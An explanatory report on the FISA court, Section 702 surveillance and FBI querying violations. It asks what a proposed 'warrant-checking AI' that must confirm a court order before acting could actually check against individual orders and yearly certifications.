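# The FISA Court, FBI Searches under Section 702, and AI That Must Confirm a Court Order

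## The FISA court, Section 702 and the proposal for AI that checks for a court order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, whose judges review the government's surveillance requests in secret, normally before surveillance begins. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without asking the court about each foreigner. Some of those foreigners correspond with Americans, so Americans' messages also enter government databases. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) staff can search these messages using Americans' names, and the FBI has repeatedly broken the rules for such searches. AI systems can now do much of the searching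 and reading that analysts do, which raises the question of whether the law should require such systems to confirm that a court order exists before they act.

### Why Congress created the court

Until the 1970s, the executive branch watched people inside the United States for intelligence purposes without warrants, and it was unclear whether the Constitution allowed this. The Supreme Court had expressly declined to decide the question, while some lower courts had sided with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a background paper for members of Congress. Then a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, found that officials had long been spying on domestic groups and individuals because of their politics, without any genuine national security concern. Congress passed FISA in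 response to both the legal uncertainty and the abuse.

The act required the government to get a judge's approval to watch a person. For each target, officials have to show probable cause (reasonable grounds, resting on stated facts) that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone line, account or place in question. A FISA court order of this kind is an *individual order*. The court has eleven members, all federal district judges chosen by the Chief Justice, and a separate three-judge court reviews its decisions. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives these details.

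### What Section 702 added

Section 702 grew out of a dispute over who should approve each surveillance target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the George W. Bush administration began collecting international communications that it linked to terrorist groups. It bypassed FISA because it thought the act's procedures too burdensome. The programme became public in 2005, and the administration then sought the court's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court's first order, in January 2007, let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link someone in a conversation to Al Qaeda or an allied group. When the order came up for renewal that May, the court took over that decision, so the government had to seek its approval for every target. Officials complained to Congress of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a stopgap law that August and Section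 702 in July 2008.

Under Section 702 the court does not rule on individual targets. Once a year it reviews a *certification*, a document that sets the categories of intelligence the agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow, and the agencies then choose the targets. The difference in scale is enormous. By ODNI's estimates the government had 606 targets under individual orders in 2025, and 349,823 under Section 702. (Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection goes on under a certification that the court approved in March, as the anoni.net community reports in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).)

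The government may not use Section 702 to target an American anywhere, or anyone inside the United States, but it can still collect Americans' messages when they correspond with foreign targets. Suppose an agency targets an arms broker in Dubai who uses an American email service. The company hands over the broker's mail, including whatever the broker's cousin in Ohio has written to that address. Nobody chose the cousin as a target, and no judge considered the cousin's case. This is officially called *incidental collection*, which can sound like a mistake, but it happens whenever a target has American correspondents. The National Security Agency (NSA) also used to collect some emails between Americans that merely mentioned a target. It stopped in 2017, and in 2024 it lost the authority to resume.

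No one knows how many Americans' messages are collected this way, though the argument over searching them has gone on for years. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a March 2026 booklet, the US intelligence agencies concede that they have not managed to produce an "accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate" of the rate. They say they are still looking for a method that would not itself intrude too far on Americans' privacy.

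### Who holds the messages

Four agencies receive *raw* (officially "unminimized") Section 702 data: the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. Raw data consists of collected communications to which nobody has yet applied the rules that protect information about Americans. Each agency can search only the data it holds.

The FBI holds only a small part of the data collected under Section 702, because by law it can receive data only on targets relevant to a full national security investigation that it already has open. ODNI puts the share at about 3.02% of targets in 2025, down from 3.67% in 2024. The share fell because the total number of targets rose by a fifth, and both percentages work out to a little under 11,000 targets. The small share doesn't show how much the FBI's searches matter to Americans, since the FBI works mainly on threats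 inside the country and has more reason than the other three agencies to search for people who live there.

### Queries and the standard they must meet

A *query* is the use of one or more terms, such as a word or an address, to retrieve raw Section 702 data. As the government stresses, a query collects no new data. But it can draw the government's attention to a named American, so the rules are stricter when a search term refers to one.

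A *U.S. person* is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States, or an unincorporated association with a substantial number of citizens or permanent residents among its members. A French tourist in Chicago is not a U.S. person, but Section 702 still forbids targeting the tourist during the visit. When an analyst does not know someone's status, the presumption in the FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) is that a person known to be in the United States is a U.S. person and that a person abroad or in an unknown place is not, unless there is reason to think otherwise.

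A *U.S. person query* is a query whose term is reasonably likely to identify one or more specific U.S. persons, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. Whether a term qualifies can depend on context. In the procedures' example, a search for "Ford Crown Victoria" is not a U.S. person query, even though Ford is an American company, because the words only describe a car. Adding a licence plate number makes it one. The procedures also say that such decisions may need case-by-case assessment by "a trained intelligence professional", whereas the proposal would give the job to software.

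Every FBI query, whoever it concerns, has to meet the *query standard*, apart from a list of exceptions for things like system maintenance and audits. The standard has three parts:

1. The person running the query must have the purpose of retrieving foreign intelligence information.
2. That person must have a specific factual basis to believe the query is reasonably likely to retrieve it.
3. The query must be reasonably tailored, so that it does not pull in other material unnecessarily.

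FISA defines "foreign intelligence information" to cover matters such as attacks by foreign powers, international terrorism, spying, weapons proliferation and, since 2024, the international drug trade.

The following invented query would pass. The FBI has forensic evidence that a foreign government's hackers, who are already Section 702 targets, broke into a Texas hospital company in March. An agent searches for the company's internet domain in messages from that spring. Because the company is a U.S. person, the agent must first write down the facts and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The query's purpose is to learn what the hackers did, the break-in gives a concrete reason to expect the company's name in their messages, and the domain and dates exclude most unrelated messages. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* lists finding and warning American victims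 among the ordinary uses of U.S. person queries.

The failed query is a real one, from the news site The Record's account of searches that FBI analysts ran on people who took part, or were suspected of taking part, in the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. One analyst ran 13 names to see whether the people had foreign ties, and later said she did not remember why she had picked those names. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, its Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), counts queries of suspects in the Capitol attack among the FBI's violations. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) identifies the fault as the lack of a specific factual basis. Looking for foreign ties may well be a foreign intelligence purpose, and a person's name is a fairly narrow term. But the second part of the standard requires a particular reason to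 think that these 13 people would turn up in the messages of foreign targets, and the analyst had none.

### What a warrant-checking AI would check

A *warrant-checking AI* is an AI system that must confirm legal authorization, such as a court order, before it carries out a surveillance task. The idea is part of a wider argument that AI working for a government should refuse unlawful instructions, as a human official could. In the hospital case, the agent would ask an AI system to find what the hackers wrote about the company, and the system would have to confirm legal authorization before retrieving anything.

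"Confirm a court order" could mean any of three checks. An *existence check* tests whether any valid order or certification covers the programme, just as a pharmacist first looks for a valid prescription. A *scope check* tests whether the order covers this person, data, purpose and date, as the pharmacist does when comparing the prescription with the patient, drug, dose and date of the request. The pharmacist could do both correctly and still hand over the wrong medicine if the doctor never examined the patient. A *facts check* looks for the equivalent problem in surveillance by testing whether the recorded facts are supported and whether they meet the legal standard.

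With an individual order, even the simpler checks can compare a search with the target that the order names or describes. A Section 702 certification gives them much less to compare. It covers a whole category of intelligence for up to a year and does not list the Americans for whom analysts may search. An existence check would therefore return the same "yes" for the hospital search and for the 13 names. The facts behind the two searches differ, and a law that required only that "the system shall confirm a court order" would leave open whether a person or a system had to examine those facts.

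As of December 2026, FISA did not require AI to check for a court order. The last major change to the query rules was the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 and tightened the FBI's rules. ODNI's summary of RISAA lists yearly training, written justifications, approval by a supervisor or lawyer, and audits, all of which are duties for people. RISAA also requires any system that mixes Section 702 data with other data to make the user choose to include the Section 702 data, or to have some other control against accidental searches. A system can meet that requirement without testing whether the search is lawful. The FBI procedures of July 2024 do not mention AI, and their wording assumes that a human runs the query, since "the person conducting the query" must have the purpose and the factual basis. These findings apply only to FISA,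 and a general statute on government AI could in principle require the check.

Agencies already use machine learning in this area by choice. The NSA combines it with human review when it audits queries, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. But these audits happen after the search, when someone may already have read the messages.

### Why the FISA record is a useful test

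Few government activities are as well suited to testing the proposal on paper as Section 702 surveillance. A court approves the surveillance in advance, so an AI would have a written authorization to check. FBI staff already search the data through software, which must record each U.S. person term, the date and the user. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI users ran queries in the year to April 2025. Most usefully, many past violations are documented. The Justice Department's National Security Division audits FBI queries and must report to the FISA court every violation the government discovers, including typing errors. Its reviews found a rising number of improper queries from about 2016, and in 2018 the court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. For each violation, one can ask which of the three checks would have stopped it.

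The list is incomplete. For its 2025 review, DOJ OIG relied on the National Security Division's legal conclusions and did not judge individual queries itself. The division audits every query that the FBI has marked as a U.S. person query but does not review all the others, so it can miss a mislabelled search for an American. In 2021 it found more than 60,000 labelling errors, over 90 per cent of which were U.S. person terms without the proper label.

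## How the court approves a single target and a yearly programme

A warrant-checking AI can compare a request only with the authorization on file, and the process for obtaining an individual order produces a very different document from the process for obtaining a Section 702 certification.

### Approving one target

Suppose FBI agents in Houston suspect an engineer, an American citizen, of sending turbine designs to a foreign intelligence service from a private email account, and they want to read the account. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division write up the agents' evidence as an application, and a federal officer, normally an FBI agent, swears to it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists the main contents. The application must name the target, or describe the target if the name is unknown, and give the facts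 that lead the officer to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power and that such an agent is using the account. It must also describe the information and the types of communication the government wants, and state how long the surveillance will last. It must propose *minimization procedures*, the rules that limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans.

Two more officials must sign the application before a judge sees it. A senior national security official, in FBI cases usually the Director or Deputy Director, certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that obtaining it is a significant purpose of the surveillance, and that ordinary investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General, or a deputy with the same power, must then approve the application.

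RISAA added requirements for these applications in 2024. According to ODNI's summary, each application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, and any evidence known to the applicant that might clear the target. For an American like the engineer, it must also summarise the investigative techniques the agents have already tried. Applicants who rely on press reports or information from political sources must disclose where that material came from and corroborate it.

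One of the court's judges then considers the application without hearing from the engineer, who does not know about it. The judge has to find probable cause for both the engineer's role as a foreign agent and the use of the account. An application can fail on the second point alone, as one did in January 2025, when the government could not show the connection for each account or place it wanted to watch. The judge cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. If the application meets all the requirements, the judge has to grant the order "as requested or as modified", according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Issuance of order*.

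Like the application, the order names or describes the engineer, identifies the email account, and specifies what the government may collect and for how long. It also directs the government to follow the minimization procedures. An order against an American can last up to 90 days, and one against a foreign government up to a year. To continue the surveillance, the government must file a new application, and the court must make its findings again. Since RISAA, the same judge generally handles every extension for an American target, and the application must summarise the foreign intelligence that the earlier surveillance produced. If the agents discover that the engineer has a second account, the court can amend the order to add it.

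If the agents cannot wait for a judge, perhaps because the engineer has booked a flight abroad for the next morning, the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once, as long as the facts would support an order. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time, and the government then has seven days to file a full application. If the judge refuses it, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use the results as evidence.

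A small class of surveillance never needs a court order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President, through the Attorney General, can authorize up to a year of surveillance of channels that only foreign powers use, such as a dedicated line between an embassy and its capital. The Attorney General must certify under oath that the surveillance is not substantially likely to pick up Americans' communications.

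A law on warrant-checking AI would have to provide for both exceptions. If it required a court order in every case, the AI would refuse lawful work on the engineer's account for up to a week, and on the embassy line permanently. The law would need to list the other documents that count as authorization and set an expiry date for emergency approvals, so that the AI stopped on the seventh day if the court had not issued an order.

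ODNI counts 278 court decisions on individual surveillance in 2025, treating each renewal as a separate decision. A single order can cover several targets, and the estimated 606 targets that year included 49 U.S. persons.

### Approving a yearly programme

The process for the arms broker in Dubai can start before anyone at the agencies has heard of the broker. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly sign one or more certifications. By the end of 2025 the court had approved certifications on four topics: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, from April 2025, the international drug trade.

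The certifications go to the court with sworn statements from the heads of the agencies that will receive the data and three sets of procedures. The *targeting procedures* set out how analysts must establish that a proposed target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or communicate relevant intelligence. The minimization procedures serve the same purpose as in an individual order, but cover everything an agency receives under the programme. The *querying procedures* set the rules for searching that data, including the query standard.

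The court decides whether this package complies with Section 702 and with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. According to ODNI, the judges look at reports of past violations and can require the government to explain how it fixed them. They can also require changes to the rules. In February 2025, for example, they rejected the first version of the drug certification because the CIA's and NSA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. In urgent circumstances the government can begin before the court rules.

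Once the court approves, the Attorney General and the Director can send *directives* that compel American companies to help with the collection. An agency can sometimes carry out an individual order without a company's help, but Section 702 collection always depends on it. The law covers phone companies, email services and cloud storage. Since RISAA it has also covered other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, though Congress exempted places such as homes and restaurants. A company can challenge a directive in the FISA court and then in the review court. If a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the FISA court to order compliance, and the court can hold the company in contempt.

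An analyst who wants the broker's mail can only then propose the email address for collection. The analyst must record facts showing that the user is a foreigner, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have or communicate intelligence in one of the approved categories. All such proposals go through the NSA, where three specially trained analysts review each one before approval, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The Justice Department later reviews the record of every decision. All these reviewers work for the executive branch, and a judge is likely to learn about the broker only if something goes wrong and the government reports it.

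### What a machine could read in each document

If the government stored both kinds of approval as database records, the fields would look roughly like this:

| Field | Individual order | Section 702 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Each target's name or description | Missing |
| Account | Each known account, phone line or place | Missing |
| Dates | Up to 90 days for an American, up to a year for a foreign government | Up to a year |
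| Purpose | The information sought from this target | A broad category, such as terrorism |
| Supporting facts | In the sworn application behind the order | Missing for individual targets |
| Limits | Minimization procedures and permitted methods | Targeting, minimization and querying procedures |

With the individual order, much of the scope check is simple matching. If an agent asks an AI system to open the engineer's second account before the court has added it to the order, the account does not match and the system can refuse. The check is harder when the order only describes the target, because someone has to decide whether a newly identified person fits the description.

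A certification contains no name or account for an AI system to match. The broker's name and account are in the analyst's targeting record at the NSA, along with the supporting facts. An AI system could usefully check that record to catch a mistyped address that would otherwise bring in a stranger's mail. But a match would show that analysts had approved the broker, not that a court had. A law that required an AI to confirm a court order would not clearly require it to open the targeting record.

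Some of the limits in a certification package would be easy to automate. For example, only the CIA and the NSA may acquire information under the drug certification for their own operational and analytic use, so a system could reject an FBI request to do the same from the agency's name alone. Other limits require judgment. Whether an analyst "reasonably" believes that someone is abroad depends on how good the evidence is, so an AI system that tested whether the belief was reasonable would be doing a facts check.

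The gap is even larger for searches for Americans, because the targeting record contains no reason to search for the cousin in Ohio either. If an FBI agent searches for the cousin, the only facts to check are those the agent writes down for that query.

### One answer for 349,823 targets

The number of Section 702 targets grew from an estimated 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025. These figures may overstate the number of people because, according to ODNI, the agencies count each phone number or email address as a separate target until they learn that one person or group uses several. If the 2025 targets had been spread evenly over the four topics, each topic would have covered about 87,000.

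An existence check on the broker would find a valid certification and return "yes". Because the check does not use the address, it would also return "yes" for a Dubai florist whom nobody suspects of anything, and for the cousin in Ohio, whom Section 702 forbids the government to target. All 349,823 targets of 2025 would have passed, and so would any address that an analyst had typed in by mistake.

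The check would stop surveillance that had no certification behind it. In March 2025, for example, the court had not yet approved the drug certification, so a request that relied on it would have failed. But the check covers a whole category of surveillance at once, so it can't separate a justified target from an unjustified one within that category.

### Collection after the lapse of June 2026

Since June 2026, even checking whether a valid authorization exists has required some care. Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. RISAA set it at 20 April 2026, and Congress later moved it to 12 June. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a failed House vote then left the authority about to lapse for the first time. The dispute was partly about personnel. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section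 702, is expiring* describes how Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

The lapse removed all of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702, but it did not end the collection. When Congress created Section 702 in 2008, it included a transition rule that keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued in effect until its own expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, Title VII still applies to these documents and the FISA court still supervises them. The restrictions on FBI queries are part of Title VII, so they also still apply.

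Some commentators expected companies to resist because they no longer saw a legal duty to help or feared lawsuits from customers. The text of the transition rule addresses both concerns by keeping the directives in force and preserving the companies' protection from liability. The stopgap surveillance law of 2007 had similar wording, and after it expired in February 2008 the FISA court held that directives issued under it still bound the companies and that the court could enforce them. It would be harder to apply the transition rule to a company that received its first directive after 12 June, because the rule refers to directives already issued.

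The court gave its current approval in March 2026. The government had not published the order by early December, but according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the same date.

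An AI system that checked only whether Section 702 was still law would therefore have halted lawful collection in June. It would also need to check the certification's end date and the transition rule, and to treat each part of Title VII separately. Section 704, which lapsed at the same time, provides for individual orders against Americans abroad that last at most 90 days. Any order the court issued before the lapse should have expired by mid-September, when the certification still had six months left.

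If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target. The number of targets alone makes a simple switch implausible, since Section 702 had about 577 times as many targets in 2025 as individual orders did. Many Section 702 targets would also fail the legal test for an individual order. For example, a foreign scientist who corresponds with a weapons laboratory may well receive useful intelligence, which is enough for Section 702, without being an agent of a foreign power.

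In a letter of 6 June, just before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. An AI system required by law to confirm a court order would refuse to act on such an executive order. If the law instead required the system to confirm "legal authorization", the outcome would depend on how far a president can authorize this kind of surveillance alone, a question the Supreme Court left open before 1978.

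Congress had not restored Section 702 by 4 December 2026. Of the bills introduced earlier in the year, one would extend it unchanged, and another would narrow the range of companies it covers and require a warrant for searches that use Americans' names or other identifiers. Supporters of a quick renewal hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described that plan to Politico. In November the Attorney General and the directors of the CIA and national intelligence wrote to Congress asking for renewal. On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of 18 November the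 negotiators had not settled the matter.

The timing matters because Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law before then. If Congress waits until early 2027, Himes told The Hill, "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposes renewing the law before January without major reforms. He told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close.

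## Whether the court is a rubber stamp

An AI that checks for a valid court order relies on the judge who signed it. If the FISA Court's judges sign whatever the government sends them, the check provides very little assurance. Critics have long said the judges do this, and the court's defenders reply that the critics are using the wrong statistic.

### The case against the court

The best-known evidence is the approval rate. Conor Clarke's 2014 Stanford Law Review essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counts 33,900 government requests from 1979 to 2012, of which the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. In 2013, according to the national security site Lawfare, the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and the court denied none.

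Critics also object that the judges hear only one side. Only government lawyers can file applications, and the hearings are *ex parte*, meaning no opposing party attends. Nobody in the FISA court has the job of looking for gaps in the evidence against the Houston engineer, as a defence lawyer would at a criminal trial.

The court's rulings are secret when the judges issue them, so outsiders cannot readily check the reasoning. The Chief Justice alone picks all the judges, for terms of up to seven years. Clarke notes that throughout the court's history up to 2014, Republican presidents had appointed most of its judges to the federal bench.

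People mainly disagree about whether the court's 99.97% approval rate shows that the judges are failing to do their job. Nobody disputes that the hearings are one-sided, that the rulings start out secret or that the Chief Justice chooses the judges.

### Drafts and final applications

In July 2013 the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the court how it handled applications. Reggie Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, replied that the well-known approval rate covers only final applications, and that the court does much of its work before applications reach that stage.

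The government normally sends the court an unsigned draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's lawyers reads the draft, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty that week. The judge then tells the government, through the staff, how the application is likely to fare. The government can add evidence, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged, or drop it.

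In October 2013, Walton reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters the government submitted from July to September, not counting corrections of typing errors. He said he had every reason to think these months were typical, but cautioned that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

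The share of applications that the court accepts unchanged depends heavily on whether one counts drafts or final applications. Suppose that in one year the government sends the court 100 drafts, and the judges accept 75 and object to 25. The government drops one of the 25 and rewrites the other 24, for instance by adding evidence or by leaving out an account that it cannot connect to the target. It then files 99 final applications. The judges approve 98 exactly as filed and shorten one of the rewritten ones from 90 days to 60. The court has then accepted 99% of final applications unchanged, but 75% of drafts. Both figures are correct, and it is also true that the judges refused no final applications.

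The real figures for 2013 differ in a similar way. Lawfare cites a count in which the court modified 34 of 1,588 requests, or about 2%, while Walton reported 24.4%.

The letters are evidence against the claim that judges sign whatever arrives, but they don't show how demanding the judges are. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that the data were "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of changes the court had required. A report on the website of the radio station KBIA (2013) pointed out that the letters could also support the critics, since the court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. Walton described the process as very similar to the one other federal judges use for criminal wiretaps. A count of changes doesn't show whether early discussion protects the target. It does if the government has to produce more evidence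 or ask for less, but not if its lawyers mainly learn which phrases a judge likes.

### The counts for 2024 and 2025

Since 2015 the law has required the federal judiciary to publish its own figures, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The judiciary counts a draft as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the judge would not approve it. The table covers applications for individual electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2024 figures are the sums of three rows in the report for that year, and the 2025 figures come from the newest report, as quoted by the Department of Justice (2026).

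| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without substantive change to the proposed order | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Undecided at the end of the year | 1 | 0 |
| Total applications | 308 | 257 |

By this count, the judges granted 74% of applications without changing the proposed order in 2024, and only 61% in 2025. The Department of Justice's own count for 2025 is much closer to the old one. The department reports 254 final applications, 250 of which asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight. There were 257 proposed applications, three more than the final total, and the court fully denied three, so the government probably dropped those three before filing final versions.

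Even the judiciary's count is a rough guide to how strict the judges are. A modification can shorten the surveillance period or change the target's description, but it can also add a duty to report to the court, which may make little difference to the target. The count also leaves out cases in which a judge's doubts led the government to add evidence without changing the proposed order, so some of the 157 applications in the top row may have changed a good deal before the judge signed. The rise in modifications is also hard to interpret, because judges may have become stricter, drafts may have got worse, or judges may have begun to attach one standard condition to a common type of order.

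In 2025, the court approved 254 applications at least in part, and for 97 of them its order differed from the government's first proposal. Judges sometimes put their conditions in a separate supplemental order. A warrant-checking AI that used only the application, or only the main order, to check the scope of a search could miss a limit that the judge had added.

### Why the government rarely loses

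Clarke argues that a strict court could still approve nearly everything, because the government decides which requests to make and has little reason to file one that will fail. Applications take officials' time, and a failed one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After 33,900 requests, those lawyers have a good idea of what the judges accept, and in doubtful cases the court tells them before they file.

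If that is right, other proceedings in which the judge hears only the government should have similar approval rates, and they do. Courts approved 99.93% of the 50,419 criminal wiretap requests that Clarke counts from 1968 to 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 applications for "delayed-notice" warrants, which let police search a place and tell the owner later. Walton made the same comparison, noting that judges had turned down only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap requests from 2008 to 2012. He said the approval rate was higher for criminal wiretaps than at the FISA court. Over Clarke's longer periods the FISA court's rate is higher, but the difference is tiny in both comparisons.

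The comparison shows that the FISA court is not unusual, but judges might be rubber-stamping criminal wiretaps too. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible, and replies that the critics' real complaint would then be about one-sided hearings in general. Clarke also acknowledges that FISA surveillance may have fewer checks after the fact than criminal wiretaps do. Prosecutors usually use the results of a criminal wiretap at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude them. A mistake in the FISA court may therefore never come to light, while a judge who approves a weak application in a criminal case has some chance of hearing about it.

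I think the selection argument succeeds, but it helps the court less than it might seem to.

The FISA court's approval rate can't show whether the court is strict or lax. Lawyers who knew the courts' standards would send strong cases to a court that insists on solid evidence and almost anything to one that accepts rumours, and both courts would approve nearly every request. Clarke similarly concludes that people should look at the substance of what the court approves and stop arguing about how often it approves requests.

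The same reasoning limits what the criminal figures can show about the choice of judges. Clarke doubts that Republican appointees explain the FISA court's approval rate, because the federal judiciary as a whole is politically far more diverse and approves criminal wiretaps just as often. That is a fair point about the rate, but if strict and lax courts have the same approval rate, a Chief Justice could fill the court with unusually deferential judges without changing it. Any effect would be on the quality of the evidence that judges accepted, which the public almost never sees.

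### The drug certification of 2025

Published rulings are better evidence because they show what the judges objected to. In 2018 the court ruled against the FBI's search practices, and on 20 February 2025 it refused to approve part of the government's package for the new drug certification.

The dispute was over one word in FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it *relates* to the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about a U.S. person must be *necessary* to that ability. Suppose an American student emails a foreign dealer to buy a few pills. The email relates to the international drug trade, but the government hardly needs it to protect the country from that trade. The CIA's and NSA's proposed minimization and querying procedures did not adequately reflect the stricter test. The *Report on the Surveillance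 Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, says it was unclear what would stop the agencies from passing on emails like the student's.

The judge had approved similar procedures for the other three topics the previous September. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of 18 March, which renewed those three certifications, the judge explained why drugs were different. A drug target needs no link to a foreign power. The range of possible targets was so broad that the agencies would probably collect more Americans' messages, many of them with no intelligence value. They would also come across more evidence of ordinary drug crime, which the NSA and CIA could pass to the FBI.

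The court gave the government 30 days to correct the procedures. In March the two agencies submitted new versions that included the stricter test and guidance for staff on interpreting it, and required staff to document why it was necessary to keep or share information about an American. The court approved these on 9 April. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the court also ordered the government to report on staff training and to provide quarterly statistics on searches for Americans and the sharing of their information, along with random samples of the searches with their written justifications and results.

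A judge who was merely signing papers would not have rejected wording so close to what the same judge had accepted five months earlier. In a simple tally, the episode would still count as another win for the government, which got its drug programme 48 days after the refusal. The grounds for the refusal were narrow, as ODNI (2025) says, since the court accepted the certification itself and the rules for choosing targets. The episode is weaker evidence about whether the court would ever refuse a whole programme, because the government could meet this objection by redrafting. It is also too early to know how much the new wording protects Americans, as the agencies began using the certification only in mid-2025.

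### What the public gets to read

The public learned the reasons for the February refusal six months later. RISAA requires the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to review significant rulings for release within 180 days, according to the National Counterterrorism Center's summary *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026). The government published the February ruling on 19 August, the 180th day, and the 18 March ruling on 12 September, the 178th.

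The published versions are incomplete. When ODNI released the court's January 2025 opinion on individual surveillance, it left the legal analysis readable but blacked out many details about targets, techniques and technology. Readers can follow the judge's interpretation of the law, but often can't tell whether the facts justified the result.

Delay matters most when Congress is deciding whether to renew the law. The yearly rulings usually describe the past year's important violations. In April, Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in the New York Times that the public was unlikely to see what the court had found about 2025 before Congress voted. The March 2026 ruling was still unpublished in early December, well after the 180 days for reviewing it had run out.

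RISAA also gave congressional leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees the right to attend the court's proceedings or send staff. The Justice Department's rules of November 2024 forbid observers to take notes, limit what they can discuss with colleagues, and exclude them when "protected information" comes up. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that staff must accept these rules to attend, but members of Congress do not have to. In November 2025, the two senior senators on the Judiciary Committee complained to the Attorney General about the restrictions.

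### Outside advisers

Congress has done more about the one-sided hearings. FISA gave judges no mechanism for inviting outside views when Walton (2013) described the court's practice in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. By then, only one company, Yahoo, had fought a government directive on its merits. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under the stopgap law of 2007, the government asked the court to compel it, and the court ruled in April 2008 after reading arguments from both sides.

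In 2015 Congress provided for *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers and experts who advise the judges. The court had to appoint one whenever a case raised a novel or significant question of law, unless it found an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 RISAA extended this duty to the review of every Section 702 certification and its procedures, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court normally has to rule within 60 days of appointing an amicus in such a review.

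The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts lists seven amicus appointments in 2024, to five people, and no case in which the court used an exception. Two of the five, Amy Jeffress and Kirby Mayo, advised on the drug certification and then on the three renewals. For the renewals, the judge asked them whether the government was reading the new drug provision too broadly, whether the procedures were adequate under that reading and, if not, what limits would fix them. The judge chose the questions, but the last one let the amici propose changes as well as criticise.

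Some evidence suggests that amici affect results. The NSA checks foreigners who apply to travel to the United States against Section 702 data, and in 2025 the amici warned that the drug certification would make more information about Americans accessible through these checks. The judge addressed the concern in the February ruling, and the government responded by further limiting how it shared such information. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff cite this as a recent example and write that the court and the government have frequently accepted amici's arguments. The example is persuasive because the government changed its practice in response to a specific objection, but it concerns how information was shared, not whether the NSA could collect it. The amici's influence on the refusal itself is harder to determine, because the judge might have noticed the missing test without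 them.

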